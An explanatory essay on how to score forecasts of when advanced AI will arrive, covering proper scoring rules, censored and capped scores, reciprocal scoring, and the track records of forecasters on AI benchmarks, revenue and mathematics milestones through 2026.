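Some forecasters think that AI may never reach the level in question, and the ordinary CRPS can't handle this. Suppose the forecaster behind A moves 5% of the probability to "never" and spreads the other 95% evenly over the 6 years, and AI then arrives in year 4. From year 6 onward, the forecast's cumulative curve stays at 0.95 while the outcome's curve is at 1, so every further year adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the penalty. The total is infinite, as it would be for any positive probability of "never".

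An analyst can solve this by stopping the calculation at some horizon, but the score then depends on the horizon. The first 6 years contribute 0.64. The total rises to 0.87 with a horizon of 100 years and to 3.12 with a horizon of 1,000 years, and most of that 3.12 is the penalty for a 5% chance of "never". The log score needs no horizon, because "never" is one more outcome with its own probability.

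The unit of time also matters. A one-year error is more serious for an event 2 years away than for one 40 years away. Analysts can allow for this by scoring the logarithm of the waiting time, so that going from 1 year to 2 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. If AI arrives in year 10, the CRPS in log-years is 1.01 for A and 0.63 for B, which reverses the earlier ranking. The break-even point moves from year 13.5 to about year 8.

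Switching to log-years doesn't change differences in log score, because it subtracts the same amount, the logarithm of the waiting time, from both forecasts' scores. A still leads B by 2.30 if AI arrives within 6 years.

Even the claim that A is sharper than B depends on whether spread is measured in years or relative to the mean. In years, A is sharper, because its 90% interval is 5.4 years wide and B's is 54. But in *Countdown Regression*, a paper on predicting when patients will die, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) measure sharpness by the standard deviation divided by the mean. They consider it unfair to expect the same spread from a forecast of a day and a forecast of a year. By their measure, A and B are equally sharp, with a ratio of 0.58 each.

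### Scoring the years that have passed

Medical researchers also have to score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Many patients are still alive when a study ends, so the researchers know only that these patients will die after that date. Statisticians call such cases censored. Avati and colleagues worked with the records of over 3 million patients, only about 2.6% of whom had a recorded date of death.

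After 3 years without advanced AI, an analyst can compute the part of the CRPS that covers those years:

∫₀³ F(y)² dy.

This is 0.25 for A and 0.0025 for B. If AI had arrived within the 3 years, the analyst would compare the forecast's curve with the outcome's as usual, but still only up to year 3.

This capped score is proper. Suppose A is right, so AI has an even chance of arriving within 3 years. If AI arrives in that time, the capped score averages 0.75 for A and 1.40 for B. If it doesn't, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.0025. A's expected penalty is therefore 0.50 and B's is 0.70, so someone who believes A does better to report A.

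But people who look at the score before AI arrives see only the second case. Until then, the best score goes to whoever gave the elapsed years the least probability, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score of 0. The score also doesn't depend on how forecasters spread their probability over later years. A forecaster who agreed with B about the first 3 years and put the remaining 95% on year 4 would have the same score as B.

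The hundredfold ratio between the two scores also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A gave a 50% chance to 3 years without arrival and B gave 95%, so this outcome is only 1.9 times as probable under B. This is clearer from the log scores, which are 0.69 for A and 0.05 for B.

A small change to the capped score can make it improper. Avati and colleagues proposed a version that stops at the cutoff only if the event hasn't happened by then. If it has, the score also penalizes probability placed after the cutoff. They said this version was proper, but Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that it isn't in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*. With a fixed cutoff, forecasters score best by putting no probability on later dates, whatever they believe.

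The incentive to misreport can be very strong. With a cutoff at year 3, someone who believes B and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.93. If they keep the 5% for the first 3 years but move the other 95% to the cutoff date, their expected penalty falls to 0.07. A person with a very broad timeline would therefore score better by claiming that AI is certain to arrive within 3 years. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues with a million cases and random cutoffs, the true distribution had a mean of about 86, but a false one with a mean of 25 scored much better (1.65 against 3.88).

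Rindt and colleagues also proved that the log score remains proper with censored cases. If the event has happened, the score uses the forecast's density at that date, and if it hasn't, the score uses the forecast's probability of a later date. The proof splits the expected penalty for a wrong forecast into two parts. One comes from errors in the chance that the event happens before the cutoff, and the other from errors in how the forecast distributes probability across dates within that period. Neither part can be negative, so nobody can expect to gain by reporting something they don't believe.

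The proof assumes that the cutoff doesn't depend on when the event happens. A yearly review on a fixed date meets this condition, but a critic who scores AI timelines only when progress seems slow violates it.

Yanagisawa points out another complication with forecasts that give probabilities for whole periods instead of a smooth curve, such as Kokotajlo's probabilities for presidential terms. If the cutoff falls in the middle of a term, a fair score requires the true chance of arrival during the rest of the term, which nobody knows. Shorter periods reduce the problem, and placing the cutoff at the end of a period avoids it.

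These methods let analysts score unfinished cases fairly, but they don't supply more cases. The arrival of advanced AI is a single event, whereas a hospital can test its forecasts on thousands of patients.

### Scores that nobody collects

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters expect to receive it. Some think advanced AI could kill everyone, and users of forecasting sites joke that scoring rules stop being proper if the world might end.

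Suppose a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability p and reports q. If it happens, nobody is scored. If it doesn't, the Brier penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 0 for any p below 1. Similarly, forecasters asked when AI will arrive do best by saying that it won't, if they expect no score after it does.

This weakens the score as an incentive, but not as a measure of forecasts that people made honestly for other reasons. Many forecasters care about being right or about their reputation, and may care little about points on a forecasting site.

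Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a related dispute about whether scores for such risks should be proper. Some researchers want to penalize underestimates more heavily, since these are the more dangerous mistakes. Karger and colleagues argue against this because it would mix advocacy into the forecasts. Policymakers can instead give extra weight to a disaster when they decide how to respond.

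### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organizers can check these predictions and pay for accuracy within days, even if the question concerns the next century.

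The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to look for the truth. In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work. But if two of them know that the third researches every question seriously, they do best to research this one too, provided that all three expect to reach the same answer.

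Karger and colleagues identify four ways in which this can fail. Forecasters may:

- adjust their answers to match biases that they expect in the other group
- ignore information that they think the other group lacks
- make too little effort
- collude with a friend in the other group

Large teams help with the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

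In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The answers became known less than four weeks later. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of top forecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The error of the median forecasts, on a standardized scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups' errors were statistically indistinguishable.

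*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls the results very promising but notes that the participants predicted an expert panel rather than each other. It also asks whether the method would work as well outside this setup. AI timelines would be a demanding test because they cover years or decades rather than weeks.

The experiment is also weak evidence on whether reciprocal scoring encourages forecasts of the right width. Participants gave five percentiles for each question, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on these than the group paid for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61). But the measure added up the squared distances between the outcome and each percentile, which rewards forecasts for being too narrow. In the paper's example, percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and an outcome of 75 give a penalty of 1,125, while answering 80 for all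 five percentiles would give only 125.

Agreement between groups can also reflect a shared mistake, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge. For AI timelines, persistent disagreement may be a bigger problem. The argument that reciprocal scoring encourages honest answers assumes that careful forecasters expect other careful forecasters to reach the same conclusion, but AI experts know that their colleagues often disagree with them. Someone who is convinced that AI is 3 years away, and knows that the other group's median is about 20, will get the best reciprocal score by answering 20.

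## How AI forecasts that can be checked have done

Advanced AI will arrive at most once, but forecasters have made hundreds of predictions about smaller developments, such as benchmark scores and company revenues. The outcomes of many are now known. Written forecasts are better evidence than recollections. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) writes that people easily forget what they thought impossible a few years ago, and that those with very confident opinions about AI today would have been just as confident five years earlier.

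### Early records: surprises in both directions

In 2023 staff at the forecasting website Metaculus scored its users' combined forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions about dates and other quantities. The Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The CRPS on the other questions, with each question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the range. The staff were answering a claim that the yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". They pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on such questions nearly a quarter of the time.

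Both baselines are easy to beat. An even spread is only as informative as the range the question writer chose. The staff also averaged each score over the whole time a question was open, so the scores include forecasts made shortly before the answer was known.

These scores are evidence of skill, but they don't measure whether the forecasts had the right width. In a comment under the analysis, a staff member wrote that the users' forecast had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. Metaculus publishes a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and makes the result more extreme. It did better on yes-or-no questions (0.182) but slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103), and the staff member noted that making the forecast more extreme had worsened the overconfidence.

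An independent review from July 2021 had found similar problems. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes the review's conclusion as weak evidence that users expected progress to be too fast. The review used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that later forecasts would not make the record look better. Users expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. Forecasts on 16 numerical questions were too narrow but not biased. Progress was faster than forecast on 8 questions and slower on 8, but only 2 answers fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about 8 should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get 2 or fewer answers in that range about 1 time in 480.

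The review also covered 41 questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. This is weak evidence that AI was ahead of expectations, because the 34 questions still open included all those on course to resolve late. Users had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the review. Their probabilities implied that about 6 or more of those 11 would have resolved, but only 4 had.

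In 2016, 352 experts took the AI survey that Grace and colleagues later repeated. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that their 90% intervals had missed only once, because AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. The article's author would have been in awe of this record if not for a follow-up survey in 2022. An analyst who scored the 2016 milestones found a Brier score of 0.21, then tested for bias by shifting the forecasts. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if the experts had forecast every development later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had forecast every one sooner by the same factor. The experts therefore had no large bias in either direction on the milestones that could be scored by then.

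### Since 2022, mostly too slow

Later records suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but on four questions about AI the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

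Both the superforecasters and the experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, a writer on AI, had joined the institute's expert panel himself in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark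 LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel had forecast lower scores than he did.

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. A forecaster with calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two out of five 26% of the time, so the size and direction of Todd's misses are more informative than their number.

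Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who took a survey around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some also gave 80% intervals, so this is one of the few records that allow a direct test of interval width.

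| Question (end of 2025) | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
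| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of all 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%. The intervals were slightly too wide on three questions and much too narrow on revenue. The benchmark forecasts had little bias except on Cybench and OSWorld, where they were too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

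*AI 2027* is the main example of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted a best SWE-Bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, after dropping some older predictions and adding newer ones.

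A pace below 100% doesn't prove that these forecasters were biased. As Todd notes, the scenario showed what they thought was the most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. When a distribution has a long right tail, its peak comes before its median, so events should come later than the peak more than half the time.

### Bias and width need different repairs

The usual advice for intervals that miss too often is to widen them. This works well for the Metaculus questions of 2021, where the misses fell evenly on both sides, but less well when most misses are on one side.

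Suppose outcomes follow N(1.5, 1) but a forecaster issues N(0, 1) every time. The 90% intervals contain only 56% of the outcomes. Making the distribution 69% wider brings coverage back to 90%, but almost all the remaining misses are still above the interval, and the average CRPS improves only from 1.15 to 1.05. Moving the forecast up by 1.5 without widening it brings the CRPS down to 0.56.

Todd's explanation of his errors suggests that he needed to move his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two. A distribution with a peak at each trend would have expressed that uncertainty better than an interval around the midpoint, which matched neither trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on the curve that benchmark scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is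 as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. This mistake biases every forecast of a low score in the same direction, and widening the intervals doesn't remove the bias.

Many published comparisons give only medians, which can reveal bias but can't test calibration as a whole. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but it would have been just as accurate if every forecaster had been certain of a score between 39% and 41%, or had allowed for anything from 5% to 95%. The forecasters did less well than the median suggests, since nearly a quarter of their 80% intervals missed the result.

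### Fifty questions can be a few tests

The calculations for Metaculus treat questions as independent, but AI questions have causes in common. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use at once, and a shortage of chips can hold all of them back. If n results have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

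n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 4.6. Asking 500 questions would raise it only to 5.0. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI questions well, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but it takes very little correlation to shrink a long list.

The 2022 tournament's results could be anything from moderate to overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters, depending on how closely its four AI questions were related. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. If a single cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters did worse than the experts in both cases.

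Epoch AI's 906 intervals have the same weakness. They concern only seven outcomes, and one surprising revenue figure caused 47 of the misses.

The AI Futures Project tried to allow for this in its February grading. Seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, so it averaged the results within each category before combining the categories. Without this step, the mean pace would have been 75% instead of roughly 65%. The writers also chose this method because computing power is not the part of the forecast they are most unsure about.

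### Choosing forecasters after a surprise

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd also finds that anyone who had stretched company leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done pretty well. Both observations may be correct, but people who always predict fast progress will look good after any period of it, so their success then is not a strong reason to trust them.

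Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, and the weather simulation shows how severe it can be. In it, the ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). Suppose an alarmist also knows μ but always issues N(μ + 1, 1), which is one unit too high. The alarmist's log score is 0.5 worse on average over all rounds. But in the 8% of rounds where the outcome is above 2, it is 0.82 better on average, so a newspaper that reviewed forecasts only after such extreme weather would recommend the alarmist.

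A proper score no longer guarantees that honest forecasts do best on average when someone chooses the cases by their outcomes. Choosing the questions in advance and scoring all of them, including those where nothing dramatic happened, avoids this problem. An analyst can still emphasize extremes by computing the CRPS over high thresholds only. This method counts every forecast, whatever the outcome, and the score remains proper.

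AI forecasts should also be judged on periods of slow progress. In the Metaculus review of 2021, fewer developments had happened than users expected, and someone who had predicted that all 41 would happen would have been wrong about 30. Company leaders' record since early 2025 covers only 18 months of fast progress, so it is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts would be in a slowdown.

### From benchmarks to arrival dates

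The AI Futures Project uses its short-range record to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. It writes a detailed scenario, later measures how fast events are moving through it, and stretches or compresses the remaining dates to match. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 at 60%. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would value so much for programming that it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

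A scenario's early accuracy can reasonably count as evidence for its later forecasts. Getting the intermediate steps right makes its account of what drives progress more credible, and each year that passes leaves a shorter period to extrapolate over. A forecaster who had badly misjudged benchmark scores, revenue and computing power for two years would deserve less trust about the third year.

But the method depends on the pace staying the same and on the scenario's remaining steps being right. In August Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of extending current trends gave nearly the same date. All three used the same underlying model, so a fault in it could affect them all. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues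 (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the estimate is roughly right, the forecast predicted too slow a pace and put too little probability on fast progress, even though its writers are among those who have followed these trends most closely. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

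Other records offer little evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. This is only weak evidence about timelines, because most of those questions weren't about AI, and the long-term views concerned the chance of catastrophes by 2100 rather than arrival dates.

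In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, where higher is better, and those who expected them later had 0.059. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group was right about the arrival date. Some people have long timelines because they expect benchmarks to improve slowly, but others expect fast improvement and doubt that it means much. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. To settle it, forecasters need resolved questions about what AI does in the economy, where the respondents' forecasts had a more mixed record.

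Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers now need to learn how their performance declines on unusual ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasts made with methods that work in other fields keep underestimating its speed. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

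Some experts don't think there is an anomaly to explain. This view has some support, since a single unexpected acceleration could account for many of the misses. But one instance of bad luck can't easily explain underestimates that began with forecasts made in 2022 and continued into 2026, after forecasters had had several chances to adjust.

The arrival of advanced AI also depends on more than technical progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by taking steady technical trends seriously, but have done much worse on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly shape what happens. For example, a government could halt development, and nobody could have predicted that from benchmark trends.

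The AI Futures Project has responded by forecasting only what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its record of forecasting capabilities is more relevant to that narrower question. But if governments or companies slow AI down, that condition won't be met, and nobody will be able to score the forecast against the date when advanced AI arrives.
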